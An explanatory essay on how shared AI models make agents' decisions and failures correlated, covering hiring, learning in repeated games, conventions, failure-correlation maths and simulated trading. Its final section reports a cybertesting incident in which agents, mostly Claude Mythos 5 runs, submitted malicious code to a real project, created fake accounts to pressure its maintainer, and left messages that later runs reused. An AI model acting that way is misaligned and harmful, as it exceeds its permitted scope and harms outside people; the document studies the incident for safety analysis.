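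Applying to more firms helps only if the firms give an applicant different scores. Peng and Garg see this as a point in favour of monoculture, because richer applicants can often afford more applications. But they say their results don't address the concern that a shared algorithm could spread a racial or social bias across a whole market.

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 firms, each with one position. Applicants did get firms they liked better when all firms used the same model. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. By human ratings, firms that used language models made their worst hires when they all used the same one and their best when each used one of the latest models. The latest models were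 more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Effort, information and exploration

Objections about people's control over their prospects apply both to using a single algorithm and to using many. If every firm uses the same score, an applicant can't learn from a rejection and do better at the next firm. A single algorithm is also an obvious target for people who want to raise their score without becoming better at the job. But with many algorithms, an applicant might gain more by gaming one than by improving, and those with more time and money can prepare for more of them.

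Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. They accept that several independent algorithms can collectively choose better people than a single algorithm of equal quality. But human evaluators and separately built algorithms also share biases, so a real mixture has less of this advantage than the models assume. A vendor could also average many algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. Building it might be too expensive, because someone would have to collect all the information that the separate algorithms use.

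Hedden and Raghavan consider the lack of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to uniform decisions. If everyone relies on the same record and always chooses what currently looks best, a good option that starts with a few bad results may never be tried again. They proved that when the choice is between two options and the period is long enough, separate groups with separate records are more likely to identify the better one. Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person, but separate algorithms still did better than a shared one in their hiring simulations. But when the initial information was pooled, a shared algorithm made much better choices than separate algorithms and learned about as much.

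### Shared errors and identical decisions

These harms can be distinguished by whether they would remain if every decision were correct. Firms would not lose good applicants, and agreement between fraud detectors would not be misleading, so those two harms require correlated errors. The lack of exploration also starts with a mistake, which persists because nobody makes a different choice.

Other harms can arise from identical decisions even when each decision is correct. If every drug company correctly identifies the same compound as the most promising, most of their work on it is wasted, since only one can patent it. Firms that all pursue the same excellent candidate may also fail to fill their positions. Better models would not solve these problems, although companies that anticipate them have a reason to choose differently. Identical decisions can also be useful, such as when agents benefit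 from matching one another or when similar trading agents improve prices.

It is hard to tell from real data whether models agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tried to separate the two in *Monocultural Biases* (2026). They had ten language models choose between pairs of synthetic applicants, and compared each base model with the version its developer had trained further for use as an assistant. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half the trials. Further training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model's preference were an independent coin flip, the rate would be about 1%.

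Bone and colleagues measured bias by changing only an applicant's name or graduation year. With further training, the correlation between models' responses to these changes rose by 0.09, while the correlation between their average ratings of each applicant, which leave out those changes, rose by 0.38. The researchers attribute most of this larger increase to better judgement of qualifications. But their measures of how well an applicant fits the job explain only 16.5% of the variation in the trained models' choices, up from 9.3% in the base models. Some of the remaining agreement could be shared mistakes about who is qualified.

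The evidence of shared bias is clearer for age. The trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. The older and younger versions of an applicant had the same skills and work history, so better judgement of qualifications can't explain the difference.

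## Do deployed AI agents learn under the theorem's conditions?

Copies of a model can develop different habits while in use, because each has its own context and memory. Hu and colleagues' theorem predicts that these differences fade if the agents learn by smooth regret matching under the conditions set out earlier. But does a model that reads a growing record of results change its choices as a smooth regret matcher would?

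### Payoffs, feedback and memory

Many deployed agents don't have equal payoffs. A hotel chain and a travel agency may run the same model, but the hotel's agent gains from a high room price and the travel agency's from a low one. Often agents receive no numerical payoff. A customer support agent may have to judge how well it did from only the customer's next message.

Agents with the same job rarely get the same feedback either, because each deals with its own customers. These differences in feedback could average out only if all the customers come from the same population.

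An agent can work out the payoffs of the actions it didn't take only in some tasks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a repeated-game prompt that states every payoff. In the prompt's sample history, both players choose A and the agent earns 4.2. Under the rules, B would have earned it 9.6, so its regret for B in that round is 5.4. But a customer support agent that offers a refund never learns how the same customer would have reacted to a replacement.

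The software around the model also affects what it can learn. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had identical agents repeatedly choose routes through a congested network and varied the information about earlier rounds in the prompt. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when agents saw their regret instead of their payoff, a summary instead of the full transcript, and less information about other agents' choices.

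Agents rarely give equal weight to their whole past, because software often keeps only recent exchanges or a few notes. Suppose an agent remembers only its last five opponents, drawn from a pool in which half choose heads. Its estimate of that share is typically off by 22 percentage points, and more experience doesn't reduce the error. The estimates of two such agents would keep moving apart and back together.

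### Regret in language models

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, gave language models almost ideal conditions for regret matching. In each round, a model gave a probability for each action and then received the loss that every action would have caused. The next prompt contained the whole history, but the researchers didn't tell the models how to use it or ask them to minimize regret. They mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Llama 3 for comparison.

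The basic tasks had two actions with losses between 0 and 10 that varied at random or followed a straight line or a wave. The researchers tested whether total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds t, which would mean that average regret was falling. They checked whether the average fell in more than half of the rounds, and fitted a curve of the form t^β to total regret, where β below 1 indicates growth slower than t.

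In most cases regret grew more slowly than t, and GPT-4 sometimes had less regret than standard no-regret algorithms. The weaker models did worse. Results were similar when several models played one another in six well-known types of game and in 100 random games with three or four players.

Average regret can fall very slowly, however. Over 500 rounds of random losses, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as t^0.85, so its average regret fell as t^−0.15. At that rate, halving the average takes about 100 times as many rounds. It takes about six times as many for one of the standard algorithms, whose total regret grew roughly as t^0.6. GPT-4o saw only the summed losses in this test, a cost-saving choice that may have worsened its results.

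Park and colleagues also constructed two sequences on which GPT-4 failed. In the first, the better action alternates, but random noise makes the pattern harder to spot. In the second, whichever action GPT-4 has just given the higher probability gets a loss of 10, and the other gets a loss of 0. For both sequences, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to t.

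A smooth regret matcher would do well on the second sequence. Whenever it prefers an action, that action gets the loss and the preference disappears, so the two actions' average losses stay within 10/t of each other. At λ = 1, its average regret goes to zero, and its policy stays within 2.5 percentage points of 50% from round 100 onwards. GPT-4 evidently kept favouring one action more strongly than that.

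On other sequences, GPT-4 did better than a regret matcher could. When the losses alternated without noise, it predicted the next loss from the pattern. A regret matcher would play each action about half the time, because it uses only each action's average loss and the two averages are nearly equal. On a related sequence, GPT-4 had much higher regret when it was given summed losses instead of the full history, so it was using the order of the losses, which a regret matcher ignores.

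*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that models "incur linear regret in non-stochastic environments". This summary is too broad, since GPT-4 failed mainly on sequences the researchers had designed to be difficult. The paper also cites studies in which models explored poorly and did worse when conditions changed. Those weaknesses matter more for deployed agents, which usually see only the result of the action they took.

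Even consistently low regret wouldn't show that agents become alike. If one pair of agents always coordinates on heads and another pair always coordinates on tails, none of the four has any regret, but the two pairs have opposite policies. Low regret also isn't a sign of smooth regret matching. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, smooth regret matchers with λ = 1 settle at an average regret of about 0.23 per round, so their total regret grows in proportion to t.

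### Why pretraining might lead to low regret

Park and colleagues suggest that models may acquire low regret from text in which noisy evidence precedes a person's choice. In their example, the text records that a user clicked on movie A three times, movie B eight times and movie C five times, then named B as their favourite in a survey. A model that learns to predict the survey answer has no access to the user's true preferences, so it has to learn how probable each answer is, given the clicks.

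Suppose each observed loss equals an action's true loss plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After t observations, an ideal predictor with little prior information estimates that an action's true loss is near its average observed loss, with a standard deviation of σ/√t. It then assigns each action the probability that it has the lowest true loss.

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ√t to each action's total loss, then choosing the action with the lowest result, gives the same probabilities. This is a form of follow-the-perturbed-leader, a known no-regret algorithm. Park and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently flexible model learns this kind of noisy choice from ordinary next-word prediction. The trained model then has no regret in the long run, even on sequences unlike its training data.

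The result is similar to softmax choice, except that the noise matters less as evidence accumulates. With σ = 1 and an average lead of 0.5, the agent chooses the better action with probability 64% after one observation, 92% after 16 and more than 99.9% after 100. A smooth regret matcher with λ = 1 would stay at 62%. In effect, λ grows as √t, and starting differences still fade in that case, as explained earlier. If this theory is right, agents with common feedback should become alike, but they would approach best responses instead of a quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

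When the researchers fitted this model to GPT-4, it predicted GPT-4's regret well on tasks where GPT-4 did well, but not on the sequences where GPT-4 failed. They also acknowledge that real training text may omit the best action or record the wrong one.

Developers could instead train a model to minimize regret directly. Park and colleagues did this with small transformers, which then had low regret on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed. They proved that for a very simple transformer, the best solution is follow-the-regularized-leader, another no-regret algorithm. The drivers in the congestion game used one version of it, the running-total rule, and their starting differences never faded. Training for low regret therefore wouldn't guarantee that agents converge to one policy.

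### Do models keep adapting during a game?

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models reasoned more steps ahead once they had enough feedback. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, learned faster than standard ones. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) instead describes agents that keep the same depth of reasoning throughout a repeated game. If that is right, agents that start at different depths won't become alike, even if they get the same feedback.

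Models may also adapt by some method other than regret matching. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) considers agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually choose near-best responses to those beliefs. In an infinitely repeated game, such agents end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium. But an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, so different pairs of agents could settle on different ones. For example, one pair might always defect, while another pair that cares enough about the future might cooperate until someone defects.

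### Do models choose by softmax?

Language models sample each word from a softmax, but the scores fed into it needn't be proportional to payoffs. If a model's reasoning ends in "heads", the model may be almost certain to choose heads, even when heads pays only slightly more.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a version of matching pennies. When the game was symmetric and the models that reasoned before answering played as the row player, they chose whichever action came first in the prompt in at least 96% of replies. They chose each action about half the time overall only because each came first in half of the prompts.

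Foster then raised one of the row player's prizes to eight times the base amount. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player still chooses each action half the time, because the column player adjusts. The models chose the action with the large prize in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% in an earlier experiment with people. A QRE also predicts a shift towards that action, but to no more than about 85% for any λ shared by both players.

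Memory can also make a model's choices depend on one another in ways that softmax draws do not. In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose between two letters with equal probability and showed them their earlier choices. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences of ten. If the draws were independent, we would expect about 12 of the 48 to split evenly.

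A fitted λ can make such behavior look like random choice. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open models play each of 144 games once, with payoffs from 1 to 4. Three of the models made choices that fit a softmax curve with λ of about 2, when expected payoffs were calculated against an opponent who picks each action half the time. Against that opponent, the two actions' expected payoffs differ by 0, 1 or 2 points, each in a third of the games. Two agents that drew independently with λ = 2 would therefore choose the same action about 75% of the time.

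Two of the three models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and they made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases (96%). They can't have been drawing their choices independently from that curve. Most of the apparent randomness must have come from features of the games and prompts that affected both versions in the same way.

Other attempts to fit a QRE to language models have also had limited success. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 decisions from six deployed models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, across twelve games. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the best-fitting QRE, where 0 is a perfect fit. It averaged 0.243 for models playing one another and 0.009 for people. On a geometric average, the fitted equilibrium gave outcomes a probability about 22% below their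 observed frequency for models and 1% below it for people. The people had played their game many times and the models only once, so some of the difference may be due to experience. A more flexible equilibrium model that allows for correlated actions reduced the language models' misfit by only 3%.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, studied older models in a bluffing game and found values of λ between 0.53 and 1.11 for five of them. But a fixed bluff rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any QRE. Rewording the rules raised GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%. The researchers warn that a fitted λ also reflects the sampling temperature and the scale of the payoffs.

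Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally reported that bluffing converged to an equilibrium rate. But their software had replaced empty answers with a fixed move that never counted as a bluff, which lowered the average towards the rate they expected. They withdrew the claim when they corrected the paper.

The variant in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025) makes λ, a player's choice precision, proportional to how many steps ahead the player reasons. If real agents fit this description, those that reason to different depths have permanently different values of λ, so they don't meet the theorem's condition of a common λ.

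### Conventions among agents that learn from one another

Agents that work together can learn from what others do as well as from payoffs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this using a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw their last five interactions but didn't know they belonged to a larger population. Each population ran on a single model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models.

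At first, several letters were about equally common. Agents tended to repeat a letter that had succeeded and abandon one that had failed. A letter with a small lead therefore produced more successes, and soon all the agents used it. With three of the four models, agents reached a shared convention by about the fifteenth population-wide round of play. Populations of 200 agents and populations with 26 letters to choose from also reached consensus.

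Populations favoured particular letters even when individual agents didn't. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By their third interaction they chose it 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M switched to its latest partner's letter, M, 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it switched to Q only 45% of the time. M then became more common, which made it more likely to succeed, and populations usually settled on it. Testing single agents without history would not have revealed this bias.

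The same experiment shows how unequally a model can weigh past rounds. When the Llama 3.1 agent had played Q twice, first with a partner who chose Q and then with one who chose M, it chose M next 94% of the time. In the mirror-image case, it chose Q 84% of the time. A learner that weighed both rounds equally would have favored neither letter, because its partners had chosen each one once.

Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention. They started with populations that fully agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The lowest share was for Llama 3, where one committed agent in a population of 48 was enough. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without a committed minority.

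Agents that responded to the frequencies in their memory wouldn't behave this way. The Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions, so after one meeting with the committed agent, two of their three memories still favoured the old letter.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks where each could interact with only three neighbours. More competing letters survived in networks with tight clusters and long paths between agents. In those networks, longer memories made agents settle faster, but into separate local conventions. Differences can therefore last when feedback is local, even among agents with the same weights and payoffs.

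Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that fictitious play with a softmax described the agents' choices better than a rule based on their own past payoffs. This belief-based rule leads to the same choices as smooth regret matching when the learner has a full record, but the agents remembered at most ten interactions. It is still the closest match between language models and the theorem's learning rule in these studies.

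Neither naming game can show whether agents learn this way or imitate each other. Both games reward matching, so an agent that copies its partners looks much like one that responds to payoffs. The two would behave differently if matching on one option earned more than matching on another. Suppose matching on M earns 10, matching on Q earns 1 and a mismatch earns nothing, and 20% of a large population starts with M and the rest start with Q. Choosing M then earns 2 on average and choosing Q earns 0.8, so regret matchers with a high λ would move to M. Agents that copy a randomly chosen partner ignore this difference, so M's share stays the same on average and the population ends up agreeing on M only 20% of the time.

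If agents get a higher payoff for choosing different letters, regret matchers in a single population approach a shared policy of choosing each letter with 50% probability, so two agents that meet still choose different letters half the time. Imitators eventually all choose the same letter, even though that is the worst outcome for everyone.

### Which deployments come close

The table compares two kinds of deployment. In the first, agents plan trips between the same two depots and read the same traffic reports. In the second, agents answer customers for different companies.

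| Condition | Route planners | Support agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | Yes, if all want the fastest trip | No, companies have different aims |
| Common feedback | Yes, from the shared reports | No, each sees its own customers |
| Known payoffs for unchosen actions | Yes, if the reports cover every road | Rarely |
| Equal weight on the whole past | Only if the software keeps full averages | Unlikely |
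| Softmax choice | Only if the software makes the draw | Unlikely |

The route planners' developer could meet the last two conditions with ordinary code that averages travel times and draws a route by softmax. The theorem would then apply, but the code would be doing the learning instead of the language model. If the model itself reads the reports and chooses a route, the theorem may be unnecessary, because copies with the same weights, instructions and reports already have the same policy.

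Teams of agents that read one another's messages are more like the populations in the naming game. They may well come to agree, but what they agree on depends on the model's biases, which agents talk to each other, and whether a few agents never change their choice.

The theorem is most relevant to agents that acquired different memories in earlier work and then receive the same detailed feedback for a long time. A researcher could test its prediction directly by giving copies of a model different histories, then identical feedback, and measuring whether their policies approach one another. Park and colleagues' set-up would suit this test because their models output the probability of each action in every round.

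## When does one shared policy produce simultaneous failures?

Many agents that share a policy can fail at once if they all meet a situation the policy handles unreliably at the same time. Sharing a policy doesn't necessarily make agents fail together, and in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, their choices were uncorrelated. But that game repeats a single situation, while deployed agents meet many, and a policy can be reliable in most of them and unreliable in a few.

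### The chance that two agents fail together

Let θ be the probability that the policy fails in a given situation. Copies with the same policy have the same θ when they face the same situation. If two agents draw their actions independently, both fail there with probability θ². Averaging over all the situations the fleet meets, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2]$$

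Each agent alone fails with probability E[θ], so if their failures were independent, both would fail with probability E[θ]². The difference between the two is the variance of θ:

$$E[\theta^2] - E[\theta]^2 = \text{Var}(\theta)$$

A variance can't be negative, so two such agents fail together at least as often as independent ones would. Their failures are independent only if θ is the same in every situation.

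This result is older than language models. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived it for programs written by people. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then taking a majority vote of the outputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ is the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on a given input. Two teams drawn at random from these programmers work independently, but some inputs are harder than others for nearly everyone, so their programs tend to fail on the same ones. (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found the same tendency in programs written by AI.)

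In a fleet of agents, the shared policy replaces the population of programmers, and each sampled action replaces a program. The algebra is the same, but an agent samples a new action each time it receives the same input, whereas a finished program normally responds the same way every time.

The failure correlation follows from dividing Var(θ) by the variance of a single agent's failures. A failure is a yes-or-no event with probability E[θ], so its variance is E[θ](1 − E[θ]), and

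$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]\,(1-E[\theta])} = 1 - \frac{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}{E[\theta]\,(1-E[\theta])}$$

In the second form, θ(1 − θ) measures how random an agent's failure still is when we know the situation. It is zero if the policy always fails or never fails in that situation, and largest at θ = 0.5. The less of this randomness there is, the closer the correlation is to 1.

### Three fleets with the same failure rate

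In each of three hypothetical fleets of 1,000 agents, an agent fails 1% of the time on average, and all the agents face the same situation at once.

| Chance of failure (θ) | Failure correlation | Agents that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in every situation | 0 | About 10 every time |
| 0.5 in 2% of situations, otherwise 0 | 0.49 | About 500 in those situations, otherwise none |
| 1 in 1% of situations, otherwise 0 | 1 | All 1,000 in those situations, otherwise none |

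A developer that tested one agent from each fleet would measure the same 1% failure rate. To tell the fleets apart, it would have to run at least two copies on the same situations and count how often both failed.

The difference matters for majority voting, which Eckhardt and Lee's model was meant to assess. If three agents from the first fleet vote, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. In the second and third fleets, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single agent. Voting can even make failures more common. If θ is 0.6 in one situation out of 60 and 0 in the rest, a single agent again fails 1% of the time, but a vote among 101 agents fails about 1.6% of the time, because the majority is nearly always wrong in that one situation.

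The third fleet is safe from mass failure if each agent meets its own randomly drawn situation. About 10 of the 1,000 then fail at any one time, as in the first fleet. If two agents instead face the same situation with probability c and independent ones otherwise, the correlation between their failures is cρ. For customer support agents, c is normally small because customers have different problems, but it can jump when an outage makes thousands of customers ask the same question or when an update changes a tool that every agent uses.

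Mass failure therefore requires a shared policy, a shared situation or trigger, and little randomness in how the policy responds. The shared policy isn't strictly necessary, since different policies can fail in the same situations, but it guarantees that the agents' failures coincide in this way. These calculations also assume that an agent's failure depends only on its own action. If it depends on how many others act alike, agents can fail together by all making a choice that would have been sensible for one of them, as when too many people go to the same bar on the same night.

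Convergence to a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) gives agents a shared policy, but a shared policy alone doesn't correlate their failures. In the repeated game of the 2025 theorem, the situation is the same in every round, so the failure probability θ is constant once the policy settles, and failures are uncorrelated. If the shared policy never settles, as in the rock-paper-scissors game whose population cycles forever, the round acts as a shared situation because θ changes for all agents together. For example, if an action that counts as a failure has a probability of 20% in half of the rounds and 80% in the others, the correlation between two agents' failures is 0.36.

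The average failure rate and the correlation together don't determine how bad the worst case is. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture how the chance of joint failure varies with the input, and a variant of the second fleet shows why. Suppose all 1,000 agents fail in about 0.5% of situations and about five fail in each of the others. The average failure rate is still 1% and the correlation is still 0.49. But the original fleet never loses many more than half of its agents at once, while the variant sometimes loses all of them. Testing pairs of agents wouldn't distinguish the two fleets, but testing three at a time would, because all three fail together in 0.25% of situations in the original and about 0.5% in the variant.

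### How choice precision affects the correlation

Softmax agents respond to evidence more consistently as their choice precision λ rises, and this makes their failures more correlated. Suppose each agent in a fleet chooses between a right and a wrong action. In 99% of situations, the right action appears to have a reward 1 higher than the wrong one. In the other 1%, the evidence is misleading and the wrong action appears to have a reward 1 higher.

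| λ | Average failure rate | Failures per 1,000 agents, normal evidence | Failures per 1,000 agents, misleading evidence | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 269 | 731 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 7 | 993 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0.995 |

At λ = 1 the agents fail often but almost independently, while at λ = 10 they fail rarely but all at once. Most users would prefer the agents at λ = 10, so a high failure correlation isn't bad in itself. It matters most when harm grows faster than the number of failures, for example if a company's staff can correct 700 mistakes in a day but not 1,000.

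Language models may be closer to the bottom row than to the top. In the matching pennies experiment from the previous section, models nearly always chose the action with the large prize. If the sampling temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable next word, so copies with identical input should give the same output and θ is either 0 or 1.

### The error that more agents can't remove

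Organizations sometimes combine many agents' answers in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as the fleet grows. The second doesn't contain N, so adding agents can't bring the total below it. The second term comes from the covariances. N agents have N variances but N(N − 1) covariances, and in a large fleet the covariances make up almost the whole sum.

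If an error is counted as 1 when an agent fails and 0 otherwise, σ² is E[θ](1 − E[θ]), and the floor ρσ² equals Var(θ). Adding agents brings the share that fail closer to θ for the current situation, but θ still varies between situations. In the three fleets above, the standard deviation of this share is 0.3, 7 and 10 percentage points. With a million agents instead of 1,000, the first figure would fall to 0.01 percentage points and the other two would stay the same.

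A large fleet whose errors have correlation ρ is only as steady as 1/ρ independent agents. For the second fleet, that is about two.

The formula leaves out any error that is the same in every situation, because a constant has no variance. If θ were 1 everywhere, the floor would be zero and the correlation would be undefined, even though every agent would always fail. Such a fault is easy to find in testing, but the floor measures faults that are harder to find, such as one that appears in one situation out of 100.

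### Do trading agents share errors?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to trading agents. It divides each agent's trades into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between an asset's true value and its price, and pushes the price towards the true value. The rest includes reactions to recent price movements and to analysts' opinions. Across many traders, these remaining parts cancel out if they are independent but move the price if they are correlated.

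In the first experiment, seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios that differed in the value gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. The paper lists eight models, however, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B, which is very small, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. None is among the strongest models available in late 2026. For each model, the researchers averaged five decisions per scenario and fitted a line relating these averages to the value gap. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they then compared the variation in decisions that the lines didn't explain.

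Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Two factors, the pair's average capability and whether the same company had made both models, together explained 48% of the variation in correlation between pairs when capability was measured by users' ratings, and 58% when it was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference.

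A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. The average over a very large group of models would still have a variance of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. By this measure, the average of even an unlimited number of models would vary about as much as the average of two independent ones.

Two features of the design weaken this evidence. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide fewer independent observations than the significance tests assume. Averaging five decisions also removes much of the random variation between draws, so correlations between individual agents would be lower than the reported figures.

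The remainders aren't necessarily errors, either. A sensible trader might react to analysts' views, and more capable models might agree because they react correctly. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder can include well-reasoned responses, but still interpret the floor as measuring correlated errors.

### Good and bad information in a simulated market

The researchers then let agents trade a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. In each market, copies of one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. Each agent saw the price, its recent history, its own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The price rose when agents bought more than they sold and fell when they sold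 more.

As language models replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. In markets with only language models, the average gap between price and true value was about 1.3 with Gemini, 1.7 with Haiku and 2.1 with Sonnet. This ranking matched how strongly each model traded on a gap of a given size. Because these agents had good information, acting alike made prices more accurate.

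The third experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of the Lite version, and every agent also read the same eight pieces of commentary in each round. In one condition, the commentary was generic and pointed in no consistent direction, and the price still followed the true value better than with random traders alone. In the other, all eight pieces said the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to use a lower one.

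With this misleading commentary, adding more language models made prices less accurate. In markets with no random traders, prices were on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with only random traders. Every trade had been in the right direction with generic commentary, but with misleading commentary the share fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

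Suppose the displayed estimate is 120 and the price is 100. An agent that trusts the estimate buys, but one that first discounts it by 25% gets 90 and sells. Each agent that sells for this reason pushes the price further from the true value, and because all the agents have read the same text, few trade in the opposite direction to cancel the effect.

The experiment met all three requirements for mass failure: copies of one model, the same commentary, and a fairly consistent response to it. It shows that the agents' similarity can help or harm, depending on the information they share. It is less informative about how easily false news would mislead real trading agents, because the commentary included an instruction about which estimate to use, and some agents may simply have followed it.

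The market experiments also can't show that similarity between different capable models makes markets riskier, which the paper's title suggests, because each market contained copies of only one model. The most capable of the three models did worst with the misleading commentary, which fits the claim, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Ross and colleagues varied the share of language models but not the number of agents, and they say the effect of fleet size still needs testing.

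The paper also describes how agents can end up in the same situation without reading the same text. In the simulated market, all agents started with the same cash and holdings, so they tended to run out of one or the other at similar times and then had to change their behavior together. Giving agents different starting portfolios might reduce this, even if they all ran on the same model.

### Repeated runs of one incident

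To estimate θ for a real agent, researchers have to run the same model many times in the same situation. They rarely have a reason to do this for a serious failure, but they had one after an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

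According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

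A rough estimate of θ for Mythos 5 in this test is therefore 9/43, or 21%. But the runs weren't identical, because AISI had set up the task wrongly in some of them, so the agent believed there was no permitted way to solve it.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Such contact can turn isolated failures into a mass failure. Suppose 1,000 agents act one after another, each with a 1% chance of failing, and the first failure leaves behind a shared trigger that raises the chance to 50% for all later agents. The first failure comes after about 100 agents on average, and about 450 of the remaining 900 then fail.

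In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in simulation. Software for long tasks periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers started new copies of the agent from the summary from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran each version 25 times and counted a run as continuing the attack if the agent completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

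With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, continued in none of its 225 runs.

These replays started in the middle of an attack, so we can't compare their rates directly with the 21% for complete runs. But they show how much θ can depend on an agent's history. If a company copied this summary into the memory of 1,000 Mythos 5 agents, nearly all of them would probably continue the attack, even though each would still draw its own actions. With the explicit prohibition, we would expect about 120 to continue, but that estimate comes from only 25 runs, so the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 310.

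### From one incident to many situations

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
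| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These are averages over scenarios, so they estimate E[θ] but not the failure correlation. An average of 60% could mean that Mythos 5 has a 60% chance of attacking in every scenario, which would make the correlation 0. Or it could mean that Mythos 5 always attacks in 60 scenarios and never in the other 40, which would make the correlation 1. Mythos 5's five runs per scenario are enough to estimate where the correlation falls between 0 and 1. For example, if two runs of the same scenario both ended in an attack 50% of the time, the correlation would be (0.50 − 0.36)/0.24, or 0.58.

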